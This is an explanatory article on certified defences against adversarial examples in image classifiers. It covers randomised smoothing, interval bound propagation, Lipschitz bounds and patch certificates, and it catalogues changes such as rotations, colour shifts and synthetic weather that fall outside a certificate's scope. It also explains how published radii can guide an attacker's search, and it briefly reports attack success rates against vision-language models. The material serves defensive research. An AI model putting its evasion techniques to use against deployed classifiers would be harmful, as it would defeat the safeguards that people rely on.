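# Certified defences and informed attackers: what a robustness guarantee reveals, and why one defence is not enough

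## What is a certified defence, and how could it help an attacker?

A certified defence is a way of building or running a machine-learning model that comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given input, no change of a stated kind and size can alter the model's output. Researchers developed these defences, mostly for image classifiers, in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong, though a person would still judge them as before. NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, traces early cases to 1988 and to the spam filters of 2004, before modern neural networks. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks.

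### One altered picture

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the usual illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They moved every number in a photograph up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, then changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon", although the two photographs look identical to a person. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture and records the change of label.

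A perturbation is a change made to the input. Goodfellow and colleagues explained its effect with arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts all n values by a tiny amount ε, each in the direction that does the most harm, and the weights have average size m, the total moves by ε × m × n. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours holds about 150,000 values, so with ε at 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the total moves by about 10. Random noise of the same size would move the total much less because its shifts mostly cancel out, while the attacker's shifts all move the total in the same direction.

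The weakness seen in GoogLeNet also appears in newer models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (August 2026) tested models that read both pictures and text. At the larger perturbation sizes, the attack steered Granite-Vision-3.2-2B to the attacker's chosen target more than 45% of the time, against about 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. The gap between these two small models is as striking as the higher figure.

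Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm. For an image of 150,000 values, the panda perturbation measures 0.007 in ℓ∞, about 2.7 in ℓ2 and more than 1,000 in ℓ1. If an attacker instead changes a single value by 1.0, that perturbation measures 1 in all three norms. The panda perturbation is therefore over 140 times smaller than the single change in ℓ∞, but about a thousand times larger in ℓ1.

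The norm and the size limit are part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses a typical one. The attacker arrives after training, cannot alter the training data or the weights, may add a perturbation up to a fixed size, and wants the model to give a wrong label.

Their attacker is also a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, including its design and weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, but this is less limiting than it sounds. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, and an attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and use the result against the real target.

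The outcome also depends on who moves first. Goodfellow (2018) observed in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the defender usually wins if the attacker has to commit to a method first, because the defender can train on it. When the defender commits first, the attacker can design an attack against that particular defence. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and it is the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

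### Surviving attacks and having a proof

The evidence for most defences comes from tests. In adversarial training, the best-known defence, developers generate adversarial examples while the model is learning and teach it the right labels for them. They then attack the finished model and count how often it still answers correctly. That count depends on which attacks they try. Stronger attacks later broke almost all proposed defences against small perturbations, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). NIST describes one team that got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that got past 13 defences.

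A test score is also an average, so it hides the weakest inputs. Jung and Szyller gave 1% of the training images a false label, trained a model adversarially on the result, and then looked for small perturbations that would bring back the true label. This worked on 91% of the planted images whose false label the model had learned, while an ordinary attack with the same size limit succeeded on 37% of normal images. The planted images are an artificial worst case, since the model had to learn something false about each of them, but the ordinary score did not show that inputs this weak could exist.

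A certificate replaces the count with a proof. Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x, and δ for the perturbation. A certificate with radius r states that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ whose size, in the chosen norm, is at most r.

The certified radius is the largest r for which the proof goes through on that one input. Depending on the method, the guarantee is certain or holds with very high probability; the next section explains how certifiers compute the radius. Jung and Szyller contrast certification with testing. A single adversarial example inside a certified radius refutes the certificate, whereas one more adversarial example doesn't refute a measured accuracy of 90% under attack, because that figure already includes some failures.

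The two approaches can give very different pictures of the same model. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. The adversarially trained network withstood a standard set of attacks on 73% of the test images, but the verifier, a program that searches for a proof, could certify only 1.2% of the images it checked (the first 500). The other network was trained to be easier to certify, and its figures were 71% and 64%. For most images, the first network has neither a known attack nor a proof, so its low certified score does not mean that attacks exist for nearly all of them. The more certifiable network was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 82% compared with 88%.

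A certifier is sound if everything it declares robust is robust. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and can certify at a given radius. Correctness has to be checked separately because a certificate shows only that the output is stable. A classifier that answered "panda" to every picture would be certified every time. Some certified systems abstain, or refuse to answer, when they cannot prove their output stable.

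Finally, the certified scope is everything the certificate depends on. It includes the kind and size of change, the particular input, the particular model, the stage of the attack (a proof about altered inputs doesn't cover tampered training data) and the implementation, since the running code has to match the mathematics.

### Three senses of "dual-use"

People usually call a technology dual-use when it serves both harmless and harmful ends. For certified defences, the term can mean three different things, and we can conclude little about one from an argument about another.

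**The stated scope shows where protection ends.** If a developer announces robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, anyone can infer that the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes or changes of another kind. Goodfellow noted that all the certified defences of 2018 had certificates "specific to a particular norm ball", the set of inputs within a fixed distance of the original. It is less clear how much this helps an attacker. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Such changes already fall outside a norm-based guarantee, so attackers who use them don't need to read the certificate.

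**The defence's outputs can guide an attacker's search.** No attack can succeed within a certified radius, so an attacker who sees the radius can search only outside it. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that does this and found smaller successful perturbations than rival methods did. The harm comes from the numbers a system releases with each answer, and a developer could withhold these while still publishing the defence's general scope.

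**Robust models also protect harmful systems.** Here the harm comes from a defence that works as intended. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, use facial recognition as their example. A recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, and security researchers call both attackers. Photographers at a demonstration might perturb their pictures so that software cannot pick out faces, and a model hardened against perturbations would undo that protection. They also describe a possible arms race in which protesters move from masks to adversarial clothing and eyeglasses, while the state hardens its models and finally turns to iris scans or gait recognition. They want vendors to refuse to harden systems for clients who threaten human rights, and to build in misuse logs and automatic shut-off. They concede that voluntary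 rules did little to restrain the spyware trade.

People who build certified models have raised this concern too. De Palma acknowledges that attacks on unethical systems "may have social utility", calls this a potential shortcoming of provable robustness, and suggests targeted regulation. Protective perturbation is still of interest, and *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) discusses using it to shield large image collections from AI models. Today's certificates would threaten that kind of protection first, because they cover small changes to pixel values, like those a photographer would make to hide a face in an image file. They are much less relevant to physical disguises such as a mask or a scarf.

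### The argument for layers

The first two senses feed into an argument about security that runs as follows.

1. Every certificate has a bounded scope.
2. An attacker can learn that scope.
3. An attacker can choose a change that lies outside it.
4. So one certified model does not secure a system.
5. So defences should be layered, that is, arranged so that an attack must get past all of them.

Nobody seriously disputes that the guarantee is limited in scope. De Palma, whose work improves certified training, states that certified accuracy for ℓ∞ changes of a fixed size does not generally carry over to other types of perturbation, or to inputs very unlike the training data.

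An attacker can learn some parts of the scope more easily than others. The general method and the norm are often public, and researchers normally assume that the attacker knows them. The radius for a particular input is harder to learn if the system withholds it. With randomised smoothing, a common method that averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of the input, Cullen and colleagues point out that anyone who has the class probabilities and the noise level can recompute the radius. If the system returns only a label, the attacker has to build a substitute model first, which takes more work. Researchers disagree about how much protection that extra work provides, and so about how strong the case for secrecy is.

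A change outside a certificate's scope will not necessarily work as an attack. The certified radius is a lower bound, so no attack inside it works, but many uncertified changes leave the model's answer unchanged too. An attacker might also be limited to changes the certificate covers. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) are among the sharpest critics of certification, but in *Position* they accept that the model's output will not change if every attacker stays within the certified norm and size. Outside a benchmark, though, it is hard to see what would keep an attacker within those limits. Goodfellow described these norm-bounded games as tools for basic research, not as models of real security problems.

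Few would deny that one certified model is not enough to make a system secure, but people disagree about what this means for certification. In the same position paper, Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theater", in which a buyer hears the word "guarantee", assumes it covers every threat and neglects everything else. They also set out the opposing view, that a partial improvement is still an improvement and that the present audience is technical anyway. This view seems right about the mathematics, since a sound proof remains true even if somebody misreads it. The warning is a prediction about how people behave, and it is supported more by argument than by any measured case. NIST lists randomised smoothing and formal verification, along with adversarial training, as the only three classes of defence that have proved resilient, but notes that they reduce accuracy and require more computing.

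The conclusion that defences should be layered needs the most support, because it does not follow from the steps before it. A second defence may have the same gap as the first. Adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another, and Goodfellow reproduces an experiment in which researchers built altered images against four image classifiers and then tried them on a fifth. The fifth classified at most 6% of them correctly. When defences fail on the same attacks, which is called correlated failure, stacking them adds little protection. Cullen and colleagues do not argue outright for layers. They leave open how a certificate might fit into a wider assessment of risk, and they note that running several certifications has drawbacks to weigh against the extra coverage. The argument therefore also needs evidence that the layers fail on different attacks, which only measurements of particular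 combinations can provide.

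## How is a certificate computed, and what does it promise?

An attacker who may move each of the 150,000 values in a photograph up one step, down one step or not at all can choose from 3^150,000 versions, so no program can try them all. Exact reasoning also takes a lot of computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 proof that the exact problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. In practice, the time needed in the worst cases grows exponentially with the size of the network. Researchers therefore usually settle for a bound, a radius within which the answer provably cannot change. The true safe distance may be larger.

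### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version of its guarantee that later work builds on. The method has four steps.

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value in every copy. The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ.
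2. Run the classifier on each noisy copy and count the votes for each label. The label with the most votes is the system's answer.
3. Use the count to find pA, a lower bound on the share of votes that the winning label would get over infinitely many copies, and pB, an upper bound on the share of any other label. The simplest choice for pB is 1 − pA.
4. Convert the two shares into a radius in the ℓ2 norm:

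R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 0 for a share of one half, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. So if σ is 0.5, pA is at least 0.9 and pB is 1 − pA, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If pA is not above one half, the system abstains.

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows an attacker to turn one value from black to white, or to change 1,000 values by about 0.03 each. The panda perturbation had an ℓ2 size of about 2.7, so a radius of 0.64 would not cover it.

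The proof depends on how much two clouds of noise overlap. If an attacker shifts the input by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but most of the new cloud lies where the old one did. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier, among all those that give "panda" 90% of the votes at the original input, would lose votes fastest as the cloud moves. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. With σ at 0.5, this classifier's vote for "panda" falls from 90% to about 75% after a shift of 0.3, and to 50% after a shift of 0.64. No other classifier can do worse, so the guarantee holds for any network. It is impossible to prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because for any longer perturbation some classifier with the same shares would change its answer.

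The certifier estimates the label's share of votes from a sample, which limits the radius it can certify. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the label and a fresh 100,000 to estimate its share, and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. If all 100,000 votes agree, the true share could still be slightly below 100%, and the best lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. That converts to a radius of about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 when σ is 0.5. Even a classifier that gave every picture the same label, and so could never change its answer, would get no larger radius. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes.

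This limit appears in published results as a sudden drop in certified accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a smoothed classifier with σ at 0.25 whose certified accuracy on handwritten digits is 96.9% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1. With 100,000 votes, the limit on the radius would be 0.95.

More noise raises the cap but also obscures the picture. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right 67% of the time with σ at 0.25 and 44% with σ at 1. They had to train it on noisy pictures, because a network trained without noise usually classifies noisy pictures poorly. Developers can now skip that step. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) describes a pipeline that cleans each noisy copy with an off-the-shelf image denoiser, then classifies it with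 an off-the-shelf classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on the same idea, using an off-the-shelf classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation uses interval arithmetic instead of sampling, and its guarantee is deterministic. It suits the ℓ∞ norm because an ℓ∞ bound limits each input value to an interval.

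Suppose a model computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "yes" when the score is positive. At the input (0.5, 0.2) the score is 0.8. If an attacker may change each value by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Every score in the interval [0.5, 1.1] is positive, which proves that the answer stays "yes". If the attacker may change each value by up to 0.3, the interval widens to [−0.1, 1.7], which includes negative scores, so there is no certificate.

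In a real network the certifier repeats this layer by layer, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) describe in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. For a layer of weighted sums, it takes the midpoint and half-width of each incoming interval. It passes the midpoints through the layer like ordinary inputs. It passes the half-widths through with each weight replaced by its absolute value, since in the worst case all the changes push the sum in the same direction. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends of the interval. At the last layer it checks that the lowest possible score of the chosen label is above the highest possible score of every other label.

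The arithmetic is sound but often loose, because it ignores how values depend on each other. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then x − x is always 0, yet interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this looseness can grow until the final intervals overlap and prove nothing. Developers therefore train the network to keep its final intervals narrow. De Palma notes that, surprisingly, the loosest bounds work better in training than tighter ones, because they vary more smoothly as the weights change. After training, De Palma uses a tighter and much slower verifier, which splits a ReLU into its positive and negative cases and bounds each separately. It can run for up to 600 seconds per image.

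### Lipschitz bounds

A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. For the score 2x₁ − x₂, this constant is 3 when input change is measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The score starts at 0.8, so it stays positive for any change smaller than 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27. This agrees with the interval calculation, which gave a certificate at 0.1 but not at 0.3.

With several labels, the number to divide is the margin, meaning the lead of the top score over the runner-up. In the ℓ2 norm the certified radius is

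margin / (√2 × L)

where L is the Lipschitz constant. The √2 is there because one perturbation can lower the leading score and raise the runner-up at the same time. A single run of the network supplies the margin, so the certificate costs almost nothing once L is known.

The hard part is finding a small enough L. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid bound, but if each of 20 layers can double the difference between two inputs, the product is about a million, and the certified radius shrinks accordingly. A large margin alone does not make a network robust. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary image network whose margin of 10.2 on one photograph falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network certified the same photograph to a distance of about 0.24.

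Designers get a usable L by building every layer so that it cannot stretch distances, which keeps the constant of the whole network at 1. They typically use weight matrices that rotate their input without enlarging it. They then train the network to produce large margins, because otherwise its certificates would be valid but cover only a tiny radius. Some designs add an "abstain" label, which the network outputs whenever the margin is too small to certify the chosen radius.

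Smoothing uses noise to impose the kind of limit on the rate of change that a Lipschitz network gets from its layers. Brau and colleagues explain that once Φ⁻¹ has been applied to the vote shares, each label's value changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, whatever classifier is being smoothed. The gap between the top two labels therefore shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives exactly the radius R above.

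### Certificates against patches

A patch attack changes only one region of a picture, as a sticker on a road sign would, but can change the pixels there by any amount. Chiang and colleagues adapted intervals to this threat by giving every pixel under the patch the full interval from 0 to 1, leaving the other pixels fixed, and carrying the intervals through the network. They must repeat this for every possible position of the patch. In a picture 224 pixels wide and high, a square patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the area, has 37,249 possible positions. A certificate for a square also covers any shape that fits inside it.

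Most of the later methods for detecting patches cover parts of the picture instead. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *Technical Report*. The defender prepares a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. With that mask on, the attacked picture and the original are identical. If every masked copy of the original gets the right label, at least one masked copy of the attacked picture must get it too. So if the attacked picture itself gets a wrong label, it disagrees with that masked copy, and the system can raise a warning.

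This guarantees that an attack will be detected, which is weaker than guaranteeing a correct answer, and it doesn't cover pictures whose masked copies get different labels before any attack. Zhou and colleagues report that earlier detectors of this type failed to certify about one in four ImageNet pictures. Their method, HiCert, allows some copies to get a different label, as long as the model assigns those labels low confidence. For a patch covering 2% of the picture, it cut the gap between ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1. They acknowledge that a stricter detector may trigger warnings on more harmless pictures. For patches of the same relative size, *CertMask* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 75.5% for a vision transformer and 68.5% for a ResNet, an older type of image network.

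### How a deployer becomes tied to one design

Cullen and colleagues point out that smoothing only makes changes before the input layer and after the output layer, so a company could apply it even to a model it can reach only through someone else's online service. Interval methods, by contrast, need their own training procedure, and until recently they worked with few kinds of unit other than ReLUs.

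Lipschitz methods are the most restrictive, since a single unbounded layer invalidates the guarantee. The networks in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), for example, need a substitute for batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales values during training, and must scale down the output wherever two branches join.

The biggest obstacle is attention, the central operation in language models and many vision models. An attention layer multiplies parts of its input by other parts, so its rate of change has no upper limit, just as the slope of x² has none. Researchers have built substitutes whose rate of change is bounded, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network based on attention) with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design that scans a picture with small filters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and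 Fredrikson (2026) avoided both attention and convolution. Their network mixes information across a picture by shifting values to neighbouring positions and rotating them. They scaled it to two billion parameters, but its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures is 57%, far below the 88.6% of the ready-made classifier mentioned above.

Patch defences vary in how much they depend on the network's architecture. *MRCert* (2026) notes that many of the best ones use a vision transformer, though masking can in principle work with other networks. But *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) mentions an earlier certifier that was so closely tailored to BagNet that it was hard to adapt to a vision transformer.

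These differences matter when a better model comes out. A company that uses smoothing can apply it to the new model, perhaps with a denoiser in front. A company that relies on a Lipschitz certificate has to wait for a bounded version of the model and train it from scratch, and in the meantime attackers can keep studying the company's existing design.

### Current accuracy and cost

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives recent figures for smoothing, which the table shows beside results for the other two main methods. A "pass" is one run of the network, and the ℓ2 radius of 0.14 is 36/255, rounded.

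| Method | Test images | Perturbation | Certified accuracy | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | 56% | 2,000 passes |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | 41% | 1 pass |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 22% | 1 pass |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | 82% | 1 pass |
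| Interval-based training (De Palma) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 64% | up to 600 seconds |
| Interval-based training (De Palma) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35% | up to 600 seconds |
| Interval-based training (De Palma) | ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 14% | up to 600 seconds |

The certified distances are short. An ℓ2 radius of 0.14 lets a single pixel value move by about 36 of its 255 steps, if nothing else in the picture changes. Smoothing certifies clearly more of ImageNet than the best Lipschitz network does. It also did so at radius 1 in 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet.

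Smoothing takes a lot of computation. Delattre and Cao report that it usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per input, and in 2019 certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Defenders can run the copies in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. They need far fewer copies if they want only an answer and no radius. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for 100 copies, although the system then abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000.

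Zargarbashi and colleagues propose to avoid most of this computation by weakening the guarantee. Without training a new network, they tune a fast test on a sample of ordinary inputs so that, on average, at most a chosen share of all future inputs (5% in their ImageNet experiment) both have their answer changed by an attacker and still pass the test. The test takes one pass, or 51 counting the votes that pick the label. It approved 56% of ImageNet pictures, against 70% for full smoothing, and its measured error rate was 2.3%. This seems a sensible trade-off when errors are spread evenly over the inputs. It is a weaker defence against someone who can choose which picture to attack, because the guarantee holds on average and not for any particular input.

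### The clauses of the certified scope

A certified answer can be wrong even when nobody has attacked the picture. The smoothing system certified 70% of the ImageNet pictures, but only 56% were both certified and correctly labelled, so about one in five certified labels was wrong.

In full, the certificate from the worked example would read: "With σ at 0.5, this smoothed classifier gives this picture the same label after any change of ℓ2 length below 0.64, and the chance that this statement is wrong is at most 0.1%." It holds only under the following conditions.

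- **Kind and size of change.** This certificate is about ℓ2 changes only, and a radius in one norm converts only poorly into a radius in another.
- **Input.** A system in use certifies the picture it receives, which somebody may already have altered. The promise is then conditional: if the attacker moved the picture by less than the radius, the original would have received the same label.
- **Model.** The proof applies to one set of weights and one procedure, so retraining cancels it. A smoothing certificate covers the majority vote, and gives no protection to a company that certifies the vote but then serves the unsmoothed network to save time.
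- **Stage of attack.** Tampering with the training data needs a different proof, such as the one in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), which deals with false training labels. Cullen and colleagues list hidden backdoors and the theft of a model among the attacks that ordinary certificates leave out.
- **Implementation.** The theorems are about exact numbers, while computers round, so the code that issues the certificate has to allow for rounding errors. With smoothing, the noise must also be truly random and fresh for each query, since the stated confidence depends on it.

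## Which changes to an input does a certificate leave unprotected?

A certificate in one norm also guarantees something in every other norm, though often very little. For an input with only two values, the perturbations of ℓ2 size up to r fill a circle, and those of ℓ∞ size up to r fill a square around it. The square's corners lie about 1.4 times as far from the centre as its sides do, and this ratio grows with the number of values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the corners lie 388 times as far from the centre as the faces do.

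### Converting a radius between norms

For any perturbation of d values, and any two norms ℓa and ℓb with a smaller than b,

size in ℓb ≤ size in ℓa ≤ d^(1/a − 1/b) × size in ℓb

where 1/b counts as 0 if ℓb is the ℓ∞ norm. A perturbation of a single value has the same size in both norms. A perturbation that changes every value by the same amount reaches the upper limit.

Now suppose that a certificate has radius r in the ℓp norm and that the attacker's limit is in the ℓq norm. If q is below p, the ℓp size is never larger than the ℓq size, so the certificate covers every perturbation of ℓq size up to r. If q is above p, the ℓp size can be d^(1/p − 1/q) times the ℓq size, and the guaranteed radius shrinks to

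d^(1/q − 1/p) × r

Cullen and colleagues state both cases in one theorem. In each case, the radius is the largest that the certificate alone can guarantee, because some perturbation of exactly that size lies on the edge of the certified region.

For the photograph, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1/388, or about 0.0026. That is about two thirds of one grey level in an ordinary image file (1/255, or about 0.0039), so an attacker who has to save the picture as a file cannot make a change that small. The certificate covers one-level changes to as many as 65,025 of the values, because their combined ℓ2 size is at most 1.0, but it doesn't cover a one-level change to all of them. At the ℓ2 radius of 0.14, which developers commonly report for ImageNet, the limit drops to 1,296 values, less than 1% of the picture.

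The ℓ∞ protection that an ℓ2 certificate gives depends on the picture's resolution. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.018, or between four and five grey levels. For a normal-sized picture, the same ℓ2 radius guarantees an ℓ∞ radius only a seventh as large.

Converting an ℓ∞ certificate into an ℓ2 one also loses a lot. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255, or about 0.031, covers perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 12.2 if they are spread evenly over the whole picture. But it doesn't cover a change of more than 0.031 to a single value, so the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is only 0.031. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 12.2 to cover the whole ℓ∞ region. With randomised smoothing and 100,000 votes, that would require noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the distance from black to white, and no classifier could recognise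 a picture through that much noise.

The table applies two typical certificates to six changes.

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour picture | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | Inside ℓ2 radius 1.0? | Inside ℓ∞ radius 8/255? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value changes by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | no |
| Every value changes by one grey level | 0.004 | 1.5 | no | yes |
| Every value changes by eight grey levels | 0.031 | 12.2 | no | yes |
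| Every red value rises by 0.05 | 0.05 | 11.2 | no | no |
| A patch of 32 × 32 pixels turns from black to white | 1 | 55.4 | no | no |
| Black and white stripes, one pixel wide, move by one pixel | 1 | 388 | no | no |

Cullen and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can work in a different norm can negate any certificate. This is slightly overstated, because the model may well resist changes that the proof doesn't cover and, as they acknowledge, the regions defined by the two norms overlap. Their stronger point is that certified radii are often too small to cover invisible perturbations, like the one in the panda picture, even in the norm the certificate uses.

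In practice, the choice of method largely determines the norm. De Palma's February 2026 work on certified training covers only ℓ∞ perturbations and excludes the ℓ2 norm, where smoothing and Lipschitz bounds work best. A company might choose between these methods on cost or accuracy, and so settle on a norm without considering which changes an attacker is likely to make.

### Rotation and shift

Norms compare two pictures value by value, so they measure movement badly. In the table's last row, a person sees the same stripes before and after, but every value has gone from one extreme to the other. The effect is smaller in ordinary photographs. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.05, a shift of one pixel has an ℓ2 size of about 19. Text and other sequences have the same problem, because one inserted symbol shifts everything after it by one place. Cullen and colleagues mention certificates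 for sequence classifiers that instead use edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, so the inserted symbol is a change of size 1.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much small movements of a picture reduce a classifier's accuracy. They tried a grid of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width or height on each test picture, and counted the picture as misclassified if any combination fooled the model. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

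ImageNet accuracy still fell from 74% to 15% when the images had a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. This drop therefore can't be explained by the movement pushing part of the object out of the frame.

Engstrom and colleagues' results for adversarially trained models are the most relevant to certificates. On CIFAR-10, a model trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations scored 6% under the worst rotation and shift, hardly better than the ordinary model's 3%. On MNIST, the adversarially trained model scored 1%, far worse than the ordinary model's 26%. With shifts alone, the ordinary MNIST model was right 90% of the time and the adversarially trained one 34%. Engstrom and colleagues also combined ℓ∞ perturbations with rotations and shifts, and found that the drops in accuracy roughly added up.

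These attacks need little knowledge of the model. Trying ten random movements per picture, with no access to the weights, cut ImageNet accuracy to 48%. The usual white-box method, which follows the model's gradients (the direction in which its error grows fastest), was less effective and left accuracy at 63%. A defender who tests only with gradient-based attacks would therefore greatly overestimate the model's robustness. Engstrom and colleagues raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet from 31% to 56% by training on hard rotations and taking a majority vote over several randomly moved copies, but they did not prove any guarantee for this defence.

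The models in these experiments are old, but the gap in coverage comes from how the norms are defined. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues still listed rotations and shifts as changes that a traditional ℓp threat model is unlikely to cover.

### Colour, weather and other unforeseen changes

Small colour changes can also fall outside both certificates. Raising every red value by 0.05 gives a photograph a slightly warmer tint. This change exceeds an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and is more than ten times an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, as the table shows.

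Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test from such changes. The expanded version contains nineteen attacks, none of which limits the ℓp size of the change to the pixels. Some add fog, snow or wood grain, one blurs the picture into blocks, and one changes hue, saturation and brightness. Glitch greys out the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours separately within each bar. Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over the picture. In every attack, the attacker controls a set of parameters, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and searches for the values that do the most harm.

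The main score is a model's average accuracy under eight of these attacks, which developers may not use in training. The table gives results on ImageNet, with accuracy under an ordinary ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 for comparison.

| Model | Unaltered pictures | ℓ∞ attack | Average of eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ changes | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
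| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 changes | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| Vision transformer, trained against ℓ∞ changes | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

Norm-based training carries over somewhat to unforeseen attacks, lifting the same ResNet-50 from under 2% to 10% or more, but most of the protection is lost. The vision transformer in the fourth row keeps 57% accuracy under the attack it trained for, but only 14% under Glitch and 8% under Kaleidoscope. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network with no defence against ℓ∞ attacks, does nearly twice as well across the unforeseen attacks as the ResNet-50 with norm-based training. Better general training seems to help against these attacks but not against ℓ∞ perturbations.

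Kaufmann and colleagues asked people to label the altered pictures. The raters were right on 91% of them, compared with 95% of the unaltered ones, so most of the pictures still showed the same thing. Glitch is the exception. Raters labelled 80% of its pictures correctly and marked another 16% as too corrupted or ambiguous, so some of the models' errors on it are understandable. The search also matters a great deal, since the ordinary ResNet-50 still got 55% of the pictures right when the snowflakes, polygons and so on took random values.

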